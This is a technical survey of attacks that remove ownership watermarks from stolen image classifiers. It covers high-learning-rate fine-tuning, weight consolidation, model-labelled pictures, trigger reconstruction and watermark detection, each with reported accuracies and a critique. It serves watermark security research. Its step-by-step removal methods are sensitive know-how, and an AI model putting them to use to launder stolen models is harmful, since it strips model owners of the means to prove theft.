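One guess at why it might be sturdier is that training on ordinary photographs has no consistent tendency to push the sums that encode the message across zero. The mark had other weaknesses, though. In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum (2021) recall their earlier finding that the scheme visibly changes the distribution of the parameters, which reveals the mark, and that a thief can easily remove the mark by writing another over it.

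### What a failed attack is worth

A low learning rate limited the attack that Adi and colleagues tested, even though their thief had enough data and time. An attacker can raise the learning rate without needing more of either, so their result isn't a worst case.

A successful attack shows that a thief can remove the watermark under the test's conditions, but a failed attack shows for certain only that it didn't work with the settings used. The failure is stronger evidence that the watermark is safe if the researchers tried hard to make the attack work. By that measure, Uchida and colleagues' result is probably the better evidence of the two, though it provided little evidence about overwriting.

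The early experiments show that customers who fine-tune a bought model gently on similar data will usually leave the owner's watermark in place. This matters to an owner who wants to trace copies that licensed users have passed on, but it is poor evidence about what a thief could do.

Owners can test a watermark better by doing roughly what Chen and colleagues did in their rerun. They raised the learning rate until the model's accuracy on its own task fell, and recorded that accuracy and the watermark accuracy as they went. If the watermark disappears while the model can still recover, the scheme has failed against an attacker who needed no knowledge of it.

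### Marks that come back

*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) compared Adi and colleagues' original trigger-set scheme with four newer ones. Two of these were Bansal and colleagues' certified marks and Gan and colleagues' method for strengthening a mark against nearby unmarked models. The other two were ROWBACK, which spreads the mark evenly over the layers, and entangled watermarks, which tie the triggers to the features that the ordinary task needs.

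The team set aside 200 CIFAR-10 photographs for making triggers, trained the marked models on 70% of the rest and fine-tuned on the remaining 30%. Their thief therefore had photographs the model had never seen, which is more realistic than reusing the owner's training photographs. They made four kinds of trigger image (added noise, overlaid text, unrelated pictures of house numbers, and photographs with small changes computed to fool a classifier). They labelled the triggers either all "airplane" or with various categories. For the network, they used either ResNet-18, as Adi and colleagues had, or a small vision transformer, which is a more recent design.

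Fine-tuning lasted 50 passes at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001. The team trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step so that it depends little on the size of the gradient, so the fine-tuning was less mild than the original test despite its similarly low rates. The highest rate was also the starting rate of the original training.

Watermark accuracy fell for all five schemes, and none was consistently better than the others. On ResNet-18 they performed similarly, with ROWBACK slightly behind. On the transformer, Gan and colleagues' scheme did best and held up well at the lowest rate. Triggers that shared a single label usually lasted somewhat longer. Ngo and colleagues published these results as curves of watermark accuracy, without the test accuracy of the fine-tuned models, so readers can't calculate the stealing loss or tell which runs would have been worthwhile for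 a thief.

More surprisingly, the watermark often came back when the team trained the fine-tuned models for 30 more passes on the owner's original photographs, without any trigger images. After gentle fine-tuning, accuracy on the noise triggers returned to as much as 100%. The effect was clearest for the house numbers. Accuracy on the overlaid-text triggers seldom recovered and sometimes got worse.

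The proposed explanation treats the loss as a landscape, with the marked model at the bottom of a valley. Fine-tuning pushes the model up the side of the valley, where it still classifies photographs well but no longer matches the triggers. If it hasn't left the valley, training on the original photographs lets it roll back down to a place where the triggers work again. Plots of the models' paths fit this explanation, since most turned sharply back towards lower trigger loss once retraining began. After fine-tuning at the two higher rates, recovery was often unclear, or accuracy swung between low and high values.

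Extracted models are a useful comparison because they start from random parameters, so they probably sit in a different valley. When Ngo and colleagues trained new models on the marked models' answers, some marks carried over. On ResNet-18, between 33% and 69% of the house-number triggers still worked. Retraining on the original photographs didn't raise those figures and sometimes lowered them.

An owner could use this in a dispute if the suspect's service lets customers fine-tune the model, or if a neutral party does the retraining. Ngo and colleagues argue that even a wildly fluctuating score would support an ownership claim, since only a marked model can reach high watermark accuracy. They don't give enough evidence for this, because they retrained no unmarked models for comparison. Unmarked models might also match their triggers by chance, since the triggers all share the label "airplane".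 The same risk probably raised Lukas and colleagues' threshold for single-label noise triggers.

The finding can also help owners preserve the watermark when licensed customers fine-tune the model. An owner can give customers some of the original photographs to mix into their own fine-tuning, without revealing the triggers. In the team's test, using one batch of the owner's photographs after every two of the customer's slowed the loss of the watermark on ResNet-18 for noise and house-number triggers, but not for the other two kinds.

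## How much data removal needs

A thief who has much less data than the owner can still erase a trigger-set watermark by fine-tuning at a high learning rate, but the model loses some accuracy on its ordinary task. Chen and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100 with a thief who held 20% of the training set, which is 10,000 images, or 100 per category. Plain fine-tuning pushed watermark accuracy below the threshold for all four trigger-set schemes tested. On a model with Zhang and colleagues' overlaid-text triggers, it also lowered test accuracy from 73.83% to 68.88%, a loss of 4.95 points. The largest loss was 5.95 points, on a model whose triggers were ordinary photographs with deliberately wrong labels, and the smallest was about 2. The overlaid-text loss is just within Lukas and colleagues' five-point limit, while the largest loss exceeds it.

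The high learning rate that removes the watermark also damages the filters that the model uses for its ordinary task. Further training repairs them, but only as well as the thief's photographs allow, and 100 photographs per category provide less information than the owner's 500. On CIFAR-10, where 20% of the data is still 1,000 photographs per category, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points.

Chen and colleagues added two techniques to plain fine-tuning, both meant to preserve more of the original model while removing the watermark.

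### Guarding the parameters that the task uses

Elastic weight consolidation comes from research on forgetting, where it helps a network learn a new task without losing an old one. It slows learning on the parameters most important to the old task.

To find those parameters, the thief shows the stolen model a photograph and draws a category from the probabilities that the model gives. The next step is to compute how steeply the logarithm of that category's probability changes with each parameter, and to square the result. The average of these squares over many photographs is the parameter's Fisher information, F_i. If F_i is large, a small change to parameter i alters the model's answers to the photographs a lot. If it is near zero, the thief can change the parameter and the answers stay the same. The thief then fine-tunes on a loss with an added penalty:

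loss = ordinary loss + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of parameter i in the stolen model, θ_i is its current value, and λ sets the overall strength. The penalty works like a set of springs, one per parameter, that pull each value back towards where it started. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, one step multiplies a parameter's distance from its stolen value by

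1 − η · λ · F_i

before the photographs push it again. Chen and colleagues scaled the F_i so that the largest was 1, and λ = 20 worked best for the overlaid-text mark on CIFAR-100. At a learning rate of 0.05, the factor for the most important parameter is then 0, so each step cancels all its earlier drift. For a parameter with a hundredth of that importance the factor is 0.99, and it moves almost freely. The researchers also capped F_i at 1/(λη), because a stiffer spring would overshoot the stolen value.

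The original method computes F_i on the old task's training data. A thief doesn't have the owner's data, so Chen and colleagues computed it on the thief's own photographs, which they assumed to be similar. This substitution makes the penalty useful for removing a watermark. None of the thief's photographs contains a trigger, so a parameter that affects only the model's answers to triggers gets an F_i near zero, and the penalty barely restrains it. If the thief had the owner's complete training set, including the trigger images, the same calculation would protect the watermark too.

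The separation can't be perfect, because a mark is stored largely in parameters that the ordinary task also uses, and the penalty restricts those too. Chen and colleagues concede that their approximation may be imprecise. Watermark accuracy still ended below the threshold in all their tests, probably because the penalty still lets the shared parameters change, and Gan and colleagues found that a fairly small change in them can remove a mark.

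Estimating the F_i takes little data. Consolidation added about one point of test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with only 100 photographs for the estimate. The default setting used 10,000 draws, repeating photographs when the thief had fewer than that.

### Letting the stolen model do the labelling

The other remedy uses unlabelled pictures. The thief downloads them, labels each with the category the stolen model predicts, and mixes them into the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues took pictures from ImageNet32 (ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures shrunk to the size of CIFAR's) and from the 100,000 unlabelled images that come with STL-10. They usually added 50 unlabelled pictures to each batch of 100 labelled ones.

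Many of the resulting labels are wrong because STL-10 and CIFAR-100 have hardly any categories in common, so the model often has to choose from a hundred categories that don't include the picture's subject. The labels still help the attacker because they record how the stolen model responds to each picture. A copy that gives the same answers on a wide range of pictures keeps most of the original's behaviour, including its accuracy on its intended task. The downloaded pictures don't contain the triggers, so the labels contain little information about the watermark.

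Chen and colleagues found that the watermark tended to survive better when they trained on the model's full list of probabilities instead of only its top category, perhaps because the probabilities carry more traces of it. Accuracy in their example was also slightly lower (91.60% against 91.93%). More elaborate ways of learning from unlabelled data brought no significant gain over simple labelling.

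The table shows test accuracy after removing the overlaid-text watermark. The unlabelled images come from STL-10 for the two CIFAR datasets and from a separate part of ImageNet32 for the ImageNet32 task.

| Task | Labelled share | Plain fine-tuning | With consolidation | With unlabelled pictures | Marked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | – | – | 92.53% | 93.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 92.12% | 92.90% | 92.80% | 93.23% |
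| CIFAR-100 | none | – | – | 70.75% | 73.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 68.88% | 71.80% | 71.97% | 73.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 71.96% | 73.20% | 73.44% | 73.83% |
| ImageNet32 | none | – | – | 54.37% | 60.26% |
| ImageNet32 | 10% | 51.05% | 53.59% | 55.98% | 60.26% |
| ImageNet32 | 50% | 58.76% | 59.68% | 59.40% | 60.26% |

On CIFAR-100, each remedy recovers about three of the five lost points. An attacker with 100,000 downloaded images and no labels ends up with a more accurate model (70.75%) than one who fine-tunes on 10,000 labelled images alone (68.88%). The same is true on ImageNet32 (54.37% against 51.05%).

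ImageNet32 is the hardest of the three tasks. Its classifier sorts pictures into 500 categories, and 10% of its training data is about 64,000 labelled pictures, more than all of CIFAR-10. With that 10%, combining both remedies raised the attacker's model to 56.81% accuracy, still 3.45 points below the watermarked model. With half of the labelled data, the combination came within a quarter of a point of the watermarked model.

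Unlabelled images helped more than consolidation when labels were scarce. Consolidation did as well once the attacker had around 30% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 40% on CIFAR-100 and 50% on ImageNet32, presumably because more labelled images let the attacker better estimate which parameters the task needs.

Average accuracy can also hide the categories where a cleaned model is weak. Chen and colleagues reported results for the five CIFAR-100 categories with the lowest test accuracy after removal with 20% of the labels. Accuracy in these categories ranged from 34% to 43% with plain fine-tuning, 32% to 49% with consolidation, and 46% to 56% with unlabelled pictures. A thief's customers would notice these weak categories sooner than a two-point drop in overall accuracy.

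Removal without labels was less reliable than the overlaid-text results suggest. Chen and colleagues write that the loss can stay within one point on both CIFAR collections. In their results, this holds for two of the four schemes on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the smallest loss was 1.5 points, and the loss for Adi and colleagues' abstract images was 6.6 points.

Removal is easier when the attacker wants the model for a different task. Chen and colleagues adapted a watermarked CIFAR-10 classifier to STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled photographs. Plain fine-tuning at a high learning rate removed the watermark and scored 82.96%, slightly above the 82.06% from gentle fine-tuning, which left the watermark in place. Removal was harder when they started from an ImageNet32 classifier. Plain removal lowered the score from 92.95% to 88.89%, and the attacker needed both remedies to reach 93.31%.

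### A dispute about settings

The best value of λ in these experiments ranged from 2 to 20,000, depending on the task and the watermark. Chen and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest test accuracy among runs that had removed the watermark, but a real thief can't check whether the watermark is gone. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* that the method therefore depends on knowing the type of watermark, although Chen and colleagues present it as needing no such knowledge.

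Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, make a related complaint about the learning rate and propose a method, WILD, that is meant to be less sensitive to it. They start from the observation that most trigger images are ordinary photographs with something covering a part of them, such as a sticker or noise. A model that recognises partly covered photographs correctly should therefore stop responding to the cover. WILD makes ten copies of each of the thief's photographs, fills a random rectangle in each copy with noise, and fine-tunes the model to give all of them the true label. A second term in the loss compares the network's internal description of a clean photograph with that of its covered copy, and pushes the two to agree:

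loss = loss on covered photographs + β · distance between the two descriptions

Liu and colleagues tested WILD and Chen and colleagues' method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, with 10%, 20% or 40% of the training data. With 20% of CIFAR-10 and noise triggers, Chen and colleagues' method at its lowest learning rate left 83% of the watermark and lowered test accuracy only slightly, from 90.64% to 90.39%. At its highest learning rate, it left 2% of the watermark, but accuracy fell to 87.84%. The best version of WILD left 1.4% of the watermark, with 90.46% accuracy. When the triggers were unrelated pictures, Chen and colleagues' method at its highest learning rate left 22% of the watermark, with 87.53% accuracy, while WILD left 14% to 16%, with about 89% accuracy.

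The MNIST results are weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' method, although they look even worse for it. Liu and colleagues ran the method with RMSProp, which rescales every step, at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005, whereas Chen and colleagues had used plain gradient descent at around 0.05. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, so the test is fair only if the rate was high enough to disturb the model. On MNIST it was not. At the highest rate, with 20% of the data and noise triggers, the model scored 98.39% on ordinary digits, above the marked model's 97.64%. Watermark accuracy had fallen from 99% at the lowest rate to 49% at the highest. Since the watermark was still weakening as the rate rose and the model had lost no accuracy, Chen and colleagues' own rule implies that the attacker should have raised the rate further. The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer because accuracy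 did drop there.

WILD also removes watermarks unreliably. With 10% of CIFAR-10 and a sticker as the trigger, one version left 97% of the watermark in place and another left 48%, while Chen and colleagues' method left between 2% and 13%. The version that left 97% also had the highest test accuracy, 90.31%, so a thief, who can see only test accuracy, would probably have chosen it.

### Rebuilding the triggers from the model

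A thief who has the model's parameters can try to work out what the triggers look like and then train the model to forget them. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) do this in two stages in *NEURAL DEHYDRATION*, without knowing the watermarking scheme.

The first stage keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels of random noise until the model confidently assigns the picture to a chosen category. Many pictures would satisfy that, so the method steers towards ones like the training data by using batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales the network's intermediate results and stores their typical average and spread. Owners embed the watermark by training the model repeatedly on trigger images, which leaves traces in these stored numbers. Matching the numbers makes the noise look more like the triggers. The researchers repeat this for every category, since they don't know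 which ones the owner used. Some of the rebuilt pictures had visible features of the real triggers, such as white patches where the owner had used white squares.

In the second stage, the thief fine-tunes the model to give wrong answers on the rebuilt pictures and trains it on a small set of ordinary pictures to preserve its usual answers. A simple version lost too much accuracy because the rebuilt pictures also contain features of the real category. For example, a model that learns to label anything that looks slightly like a frog as a truck gets worse at recognizing frogs.

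Lu and colleagues reduced the damage by checking whether all triggers share one label. When they do, the model has learned to put many odd pictures in that category along with the ordinary ones, and its predictions for the category change less than those for other categories when noise is added to the pixels and parameters. If one category stands out in this way, the thief can leave the others alone. The method also ranks the rebuilt pictures by how strongly they activate the neurons most typical of the category. The thief uses the top half in place of ordinary photographs and trains the model to forget only the bottom half. For shared-label schemes, these substitutes work well enough that the attack needs no outside data.

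The tests covered ten published trigger-set schemes. For each, the researchers rescaled watermark accuracy so that 50% is the decision threshold, which they set from 20 unmarked models. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1,000 labelled photographs, 2% of the training set, brought all ten watermarks below the threshold. With the same photographs, plain fine-tuning at Chen and colleagues' learning rate brought only three below it, with test accuracies of 85.5%, 84.6% and 66.1%, and left two others almost unchanged.

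That last result differs from the 20% experiments, in which fine-tuning always removed the watermark and only accuracy suffered. With very little data, plain fine-tuning can lower accuracy and still leave the watermark in place. One pass over 1,000 photographs in batches of 128 takes about eight steps, and the model soon fits so few images almost perfectly, after which its parameters barely change.

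### What counts as success

Lu and colleagues count a watermark as removed if the cleaned model keeps at least 90% of its test accuracy. This is a loose threshold, since a classifier that starts at 93.9% accuracy can fall to 84.5%, raising its error rate from 6.1% to 15.5%. They defend it by noting that Lukas and colleagues, who allowed a loss of five points, gave attackers over 30% of the training data. The defence is reasonable for comparing methods when attackers have little data, but it doesn't make the extra errors matter less to the model's users.

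Counting the CIFAR-10 results again with the five-point limit changes them as follows:

| Thief's data | Schemes tested | Removed, 90% of accuracy kept | Removed, at most 5 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 photographs | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| none | 5 | 5 | 4 |

One of the nine successes in the middle row kept 89.9% of its accuracy, so strictly it misses the looser limit too.

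The loss varies widely between schemes. With 1,000 labelled photographs, six of the ten cleaned models lost two points or less, but the model with Adi and colleagues' abstract images lost 7.9. The five schemes in the bottom row all use one shared label, and their losses without any data ranged from 3.3 to 5.5 points. Chen and colleagues' thief had no labels but had downloaded 100,000 pictures. On the overlaid text, the only scheme both teams tested without labels, that thief's model lost 0.7 points, compared with 4.0 without any data.

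The attack was much less successful on CIFAR-100. With 1,000 labelled photographs, only three of the ten watermarks fell below the threshold, and with no data only one of five did. These figures, from the appendix, contradict the main text, where Lu and colleagues say the CIFAR-100 results were similar.

Part of the reason is that the threshold is very low with a hundred categories, about 1.8% for Adi and colleagues' triggers. Converted back from the rescaled figures, the seven surviving marks had watermark accuracies of roughly 2% to 22%, so the attack had destroyed most of each mark. But a model that matches 22 triggers out of 100 is still very likely a copy, since an independently trained model would match only one or two. That model had also lost almost 11 points of test accuracy.

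An attacker with more data can do better against the difficult schemes. Lu and colleagues tested three watermarks on CIFAR-10, raising the share of labelled data from 2% to a third. For a watermark based on photographs slightly altered to confuse the classifier, test accuracy after removal rose from 88.1% to 92.8%, although the watermark then ended up just above the threshold. For the other two, accuracy was already above 93% with 2% of the data labelled and barely changed.

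A rebuilt trigger is only an approximation, but unlearning it can remove the watermark because models also respond to triggers similar to the real one. To block this attack, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, train the model on two sets of pictures, one with the exact trigger and the owner's label, and one with slightly altered triggers and the true label. The model learns to respond only to the exact trigger, so unlearning an approximation no longer affects the real one. They report that the watermark resists six removal attacks, including Lu and colleagues'.

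Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, tested removal with 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 photographs. None of eight earlier methods removed every watermark tested, and they did worst on watermarks that share features with the ordinary task. The team then built an attack for those watermarks. Because the triggers are ordinary photographs with an added pattern, the attack strongly alters the thief's own photographs, gives them random labels and trains the model on them. This scrambles the model's answers in the region where the triggers probably lie. The attack removed the watermarks and lowered accuracy by at most 1.15 points. The team's new watermark, an extra category made of varied pictures from outside the task, still worked on at least 70% of its triggers after this attack. That result is encouraging, but it is not yet a stress test, because it comes from the watermark's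 designers and the attack was aimed at a different kind of watermark.

### Amount, labels and similarity

An attacker may have too little data, lack labels for it, or have data that shows different things from the model's training data. These experiments often change two of these factors at once. Lu and colleagues' comparison of 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs with 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 photographs changes all three, so the extra loss of up to 5.6 points in the unlabelled case can't be attributed to any one of them.

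The amount of data clearly matters if the thief uses plain fine-tuning. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, going from 10,000 to 40,000 labelled CIFAR-100 photographs raised the result for the overlaid-text watermark by 5.4 points. When they also used unlabelled pictures, the same increase raised it by 3.5 points.

Labels seem to matter least. The thief can use the stolen model to label pictures, and its mistakes do little harm because the thief wants to reproduce its behaviour, mistakes included. When Chen and colleagues' thief already had 100,000 downloaded, unlabelled pictures, adding 10,000 labelled CIFAR-100 photographs improved the overlaid-text result by only 1.2 points. Even that overstates the value of the labels, because the added photographs also resembled the task more closely than the downloaded pictures did. The cleanest test would compare fine-tuning on the same photographs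 with their true labels and with the stolen model's labels, but none of these teams reports one.

Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence on how similar the thief's pictures need to be to the model's training data. Their method stretches, shifts and distorts pictures slightly. A model can still recognise an ordinary photograph after these changes, but often no longer responds to a trigger. The thief fine-tunes on distorted pictures with the stolen model's labels, and then distorts every customer's picture before passing it to the model, so the method combines removal with suppression. Each test used 25,000 unlabelled pictures, and only their source varied. With CIFAR-100 pictures, the CIFAR-100 classifiers were 73% to 74% accurate, close to their original 73% to 75%. With CIFAR-10 pictures, they were 69% to 70% accurate. CIFAR-10 classifiers lost about two points when the pictures came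 from a different collection. The matching pictures were altered versions of the owner's training photographs, which a real thief would seldom have, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

Having pictures similar to the training data therefore appears to matter more to an attacker than having many pictures, and much more than having labels. Even a few similar pictures help a lot. When Chen and colleagues' attacker had no labelled photographs, the choice between STL-10 and ImageNet32 as the source of unlabelled pictures changed the result by up to six points. When the attacker also had 20% of the real training set, that choice changed the result by less than half a point.

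As a baseline, Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned on 25,000 model-labelled pictures without the distortions. This left 59% to 100% of the mark in place, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' success without labels. The length of the run may explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues trained for 2,500 steps (10 passes in batches of 100), while a single pass over STL-10's unlabelled pictures takes 1,000. The settings differ in other ways too, and nobody seems to have checked which difference is responsible.

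Adi and colleagues' watermark, which uses abstract images with random labels as triggers, is often hard to remove without suitable pictures. When Chen and colleagues' thief had only STL-10's unlabelled pictures, removing this mark caused the largest losses in accuracy on both CIFAR collections, though not on ImageNet32, where removing triggers made by slightly altering photographs to confuse the classifier caused larger losses. It was also the only mark on CIFAR-10 classifiers that Lu and colleagues could not push below the threshold with CIFAR-100 pictures. They suggest that unrelated pictures activate some of the same neurons as the abstract triggers. If so, a thief who trains the stolen model to keep its answers on unrelated pictures also preserves part of the mark. The abstract images offered no special protection against Guo and colleagues' distortions, and at most 8% of them still worked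 afterwards.

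## What the thief gains by knowing about the watermark

Fine-tuning at a high learning rate can remove a watermark even if the thief knows nothing about it. Boenisch's conditions for removal nevertheless include knowing that the model has a watermark and knowing which scheme the owner used. Several teams have built attacks that depend on such knowledge, and one team has compared thieves who know the scheme with thieves who don't.

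### Signs of a watermark in the parameters

A thief who inspects the parameters can often spot Uchida and colleagues' watermark. The message loss E_R keeps falling as the sums that encode the bits move further from zero, so training keeps spreading out the layer's parameters even after every bit reads correctly. This is probably why Wang and Kerschbaum found that the mark shows up in a histogram of the layer. Li and colleagues note that the parameter distribution changes dramatically when the owner trains with Adam. *DICTION* (2022), which proposes a competing weight watermark, claims that a thief can detect and erase the mark without the key.

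Property inference automates this inspection. The thief trains many models, marks half of them with the suspected scheme, and trains a detector to tell marked models from unmarked ones. Wang and Kerschbaum tested an extreme version, in which the thief knew the owner's training data, the network design and the layer that held the mark. They trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked copies of a small digit classifier, and the detector was more than 90% accurate on all three weight-watermark schemes they tested.

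Their own scheme, RIGA, is meant to defeat such a detector. The owner trains the model on a loss with three terms:

total loss = E₀ + λ₁ · E_wm + λ₂ · E_det

E₀ is the ordinary loss and E_wm the message loss. E_det is high when a detector network can tell the marked layer from the same layer in unmarked models. The owner alternates between training the detector and the classifier, so the detector gets better at finding the mark while the classifier's parameters move towards values the detector classifies as ordinary. With this term, the thief's detector seldom exceeded 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Hiding the mark takes a lot of computation because the detector needs examples of ordinary parameters. The team trained 500 unmarked models for each task, which is practical for a digit classifier but not for a large model.

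RIGA also replaces Uchida and colleagues' key, the table of random numbers, with a small neural network that reads the message from the parameters. Wang and Kerschbaum argue that the table is too simple, because a thief who writes a new message with a random table is likely to draw rows that resemble some of the owner's and so overwrite those bits. A neural network is much harder to match by chance. In their tests, writing a second message twice as long as the first left every bit of the original readable.

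Fine-tuning didn't help the thief either. By the time the RIGA message was noticeably damaged, the digit classifier's accuracy had fallen to about 10%, no better than guessing. This happened at learning rates between 0.03 and 0.05. If the fine-tuning used Adam, as the original training did, these rates are extremely high, and the model's collapse is weak evidence that the watermark resists fine-tuning. Another run gives better evidence. It started at a rate of 0.0001 and doubled the rate every 10 passes. At moderately high rates the model lost accuracy and recovered, as Chen and colleagues' models had, but the message didn't change noticeably. RIGA's designers ran all these tests themselves.

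### Signs of a trigger set

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, applied property inference to Adi and colleagues' abstract-image watermark, using activations instead of parameters. They fed 10,000 test photographs into each of 10 marked and 10 unmarked classifiers, recorded the output of the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the picture with filters), and trained a detector on random samples of these outputs. They also tested whether the detector worked on models for a different task, for instance by training it on CIFAR-10 classifiers and testing it on classifiers for ten of the CIFAR-100 categories.

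The detector was right 74% of the time on average, with results between 60% and 87%. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the attack "fully distinguishes" marked models from unmarked ones. Even when the team trained and tested the detector on CIFAR-10 models, it was right only 63% of the time.

A detector with 74% accuracy is also less informative than it sounds if watermarks are rare. Suppose one model in ten is watermarked and the detector is equally accurate on marked and unmarked models. Of 100 models, it flags about 7 of the 10 marked ones and 23 of the 90 unmarked ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms are correct.

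Property inference also requires the thief to know more than they are trying to find out. To produce marked examples for the detector, the thief must already have a watermarking scheme in mind, and must have the data and computing power to train 20 good classifiers on a similar task, which reduces the need to steal one.

Another way to find a trigger set is to search for the trigger, which takes only the stolen model and some pictures. Making an ordinary classifier label a photograph of a ship as an automobile takes fairly large changes to the photograph. If the owner has trained the model to label anything with a white square in the corner as an automobile, the same small change works for every photograph. A thief can therefore measure the smallest change that moves pictures into each category. If one category needs an unusually small change, the owner probably used it for the triggers.

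Wang, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Detect and remove watermark in deep neural networks via generative adversarial networks*, do this with a network that learns to produce the changes. If no category stands out, they leave the model unchanged. Otherwise they add the recovered pattern to clean images, label these correctly and fine-tune the model on them. Using at most 10% of the training data, they reduced watermark accuracy from about 100% to under 2% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST and less than three on CIFAR-10. The patterns recovered on CIFAR-10 were in roughly the right position but didn't look much like the real triggers.

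The team tested only two triggers, a white square and the word "TEST", both in the lower right corner and both with one shared label. These are the easiest cases for this kind of search. Adi and colleagues' abstract images have random labels and no common pattern, so there may be no category that stands out. The team also set the size that counted as suspicious from its experiments, and a thief with a different model would have to set it without knowing the right answer.

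### Removing a watermark without confirming it

In *Neural Network Laundering*, Aiken, Kim and Woo found that the search did not reliably identify the category the owner had used when the triggers were noise or unrelated pictures. Their thief assumes that the model is watermarked and carries out the removal whatever the search finds.

The thief first computes a candidate trigger for every category and lays these over clean photographs. Next, the thief finds the neurons that respond much more strongly to the altered photographs than to the clean ones, and sets their incoming weights to zero. Finally, the thief retrains the model on the altered photographs with their correct labels. Unrelated pictures have no correct label, so the thief also trains the model to put the recovered patterns into the category that looks least likely to carry the watermark. If the search wrongly picks the owner's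 category, the retraining could strengthen the watermark.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results after one round. The threshold is the highest watermark accuracy that an unmarked model reached.

| Trigger images | Thief's share of the data | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Watermark accuracy after | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaid text | 0.6% | 90.24% | 87.65% | 1.4% | 5% |
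| Noise | 0.6% | 89.01% | 84.14% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Unrelated pictures | 0.6% | 89.77% | 85.34% | 16% | 52% |
| Abstract images, added to a finished model | 10.8% | 91.55% | 88.25% | 7% | 12% |
| Abstract images, trained in from the start | 10.8% | 91.85% | 84.73% | 7% | 12% |

All five watermarks fell below their thresholds, although the last model lost more than the five points of accuracy that Lukas and colleagues allow. The threshold for unrelated pictures is high because they all share one label.

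The thief had only a few dozen photographs per category in the first three tests. Lu and colleagues later used similarly little data to rebuild triggers from a model's stored statistics. In both cases the thief used the stolen file to make up for not knowing the scheme.

### What it is worth to know that a mark exists

A thief who can try fine-tuning without a warning gains little from one. Suppose that removal costs the thief an amount c in lost accuracy and effort, that being caught costs L, and that the thief puts the probability of a watermark at p. Removal is then worthwhile if

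p > c / L

With no information, p might be 50%. A 74% detector would raise it to 74% or lower it to 26%, which changes whether the thief should remove the watermark only if being caught is between about 1.4 and 3.8 times as bad as removing it. For a company that runs a service on a stolen model, a lawsuit is probably much worse than that, so it would remove the watermark whatever the detector's result. The detector matters more to a thief with little data, for whom c is large.

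Knowing about the watermark mainly gives the thief a reason to try to remove it. A thief who has never heard of model watermarks may fine-tune a copy only lightly, which usually leaves the watermark in place.

Knowing that the mark is probably a trigger set also lets the thief suppress it without changing the model. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, trained one autoencoder per category on ordinary photographs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and redraws it, and it redraws unfamiliar pictures badly. The thief can withhold the model's true answer when a query is redrawn badly. On 38 of 55 marked models, this filter distinguished trigger images from ordinary ones at least 85% of the time. It worked worst on triggers that were ordinary photographs with wrong labels, since nothing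 about them looks unusual.

The thief could also use a detector to decide when to stop removing the watermark, as Shafieinejad and colleagues propose, since the thief can't measure watermark accuracy. This matters for their removal attack, which first penalizes large parameters until the watermark is gone. The penalty is like the weight decay in the toy model but much stronger. The attack then repairs the damage by fine-tuning on photographs that the stolen model has labelled. On CIFAR-10 the whole attack took 20 to 33 minutes, compared with 112 to 178 minutes to train the marked model.

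But the researchers decided when to stop the penalty stage by looking at the watermark accuracy, which a thief can't see. They didn't use their detector for this, and it might do the job badly because it was trained to separate marked models from models that never had a mark, and a model after removal is neither. Aiken and colleagues offer a cruder rule of repeating their procedure no more than about three times, because further rounds reduce the model's accuracy and remove little more of the mark.

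### Tailoring the attack to the scheme

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much an attacker gains by knowing the scheme. They watermarked 55 models, one for each pairing of 11 trigger-set schemes with five image collections, which were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). Eight of the schemes had already passed their designers' fine-tuning tests, but none had been tested against an attacker who knew the scheme.

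Both kinds of thief in the experiment knew that the model was watermarked. Both had half of the test set (5,000 photographs for CIFAR-10) and none of the owner's training data. To protect test accuracy, they added pictures from another dataset, such as CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 model, and labelled them with the stolen model, as Chen and colleagues had done. They fine-tuned for 10 passes with Adam.

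The adaptive thief also knew how the scheme produces trigger images, though not which pictures the owner had started from. This thief trained an autoencoder to make imitations by minimising

loss = L_ae(x, x′) + λ · L_f(y, f(x′))

Here x is a starting picture, x′ is the autoencoder's version of it, and f is the stolen model. The first term keeps x′ looking like one of the scheme's triggers. For Adi and colleagues' scheme, the thief would start from abstract images found online and require x′ to stay close to them. The second term is small when the stolen model puts x′ into category y. Since the thief doesn't know which labels the owner used, they have to run the procedure once for each category. Each run takes 3 to 12 minutes, which adds up to between 5 and 20 hours for CIFAR-100. The thief then gives the imitation triggers random wrong labels and includes them in the fine-tuning, so that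 the model unlearns its response to them.

The table shows the watermark accuracy that remained in some of the models.

| Trigger images | Model | Scheme unknown | Scheme known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | CIFAR-10 | 99.14% | 3.78% |
| Unrelated pictures | CIFAR-10 | 99.10% | 17.26% |
| Photographs altered to confuse the classifier | GTSRB | 79% | 8% |
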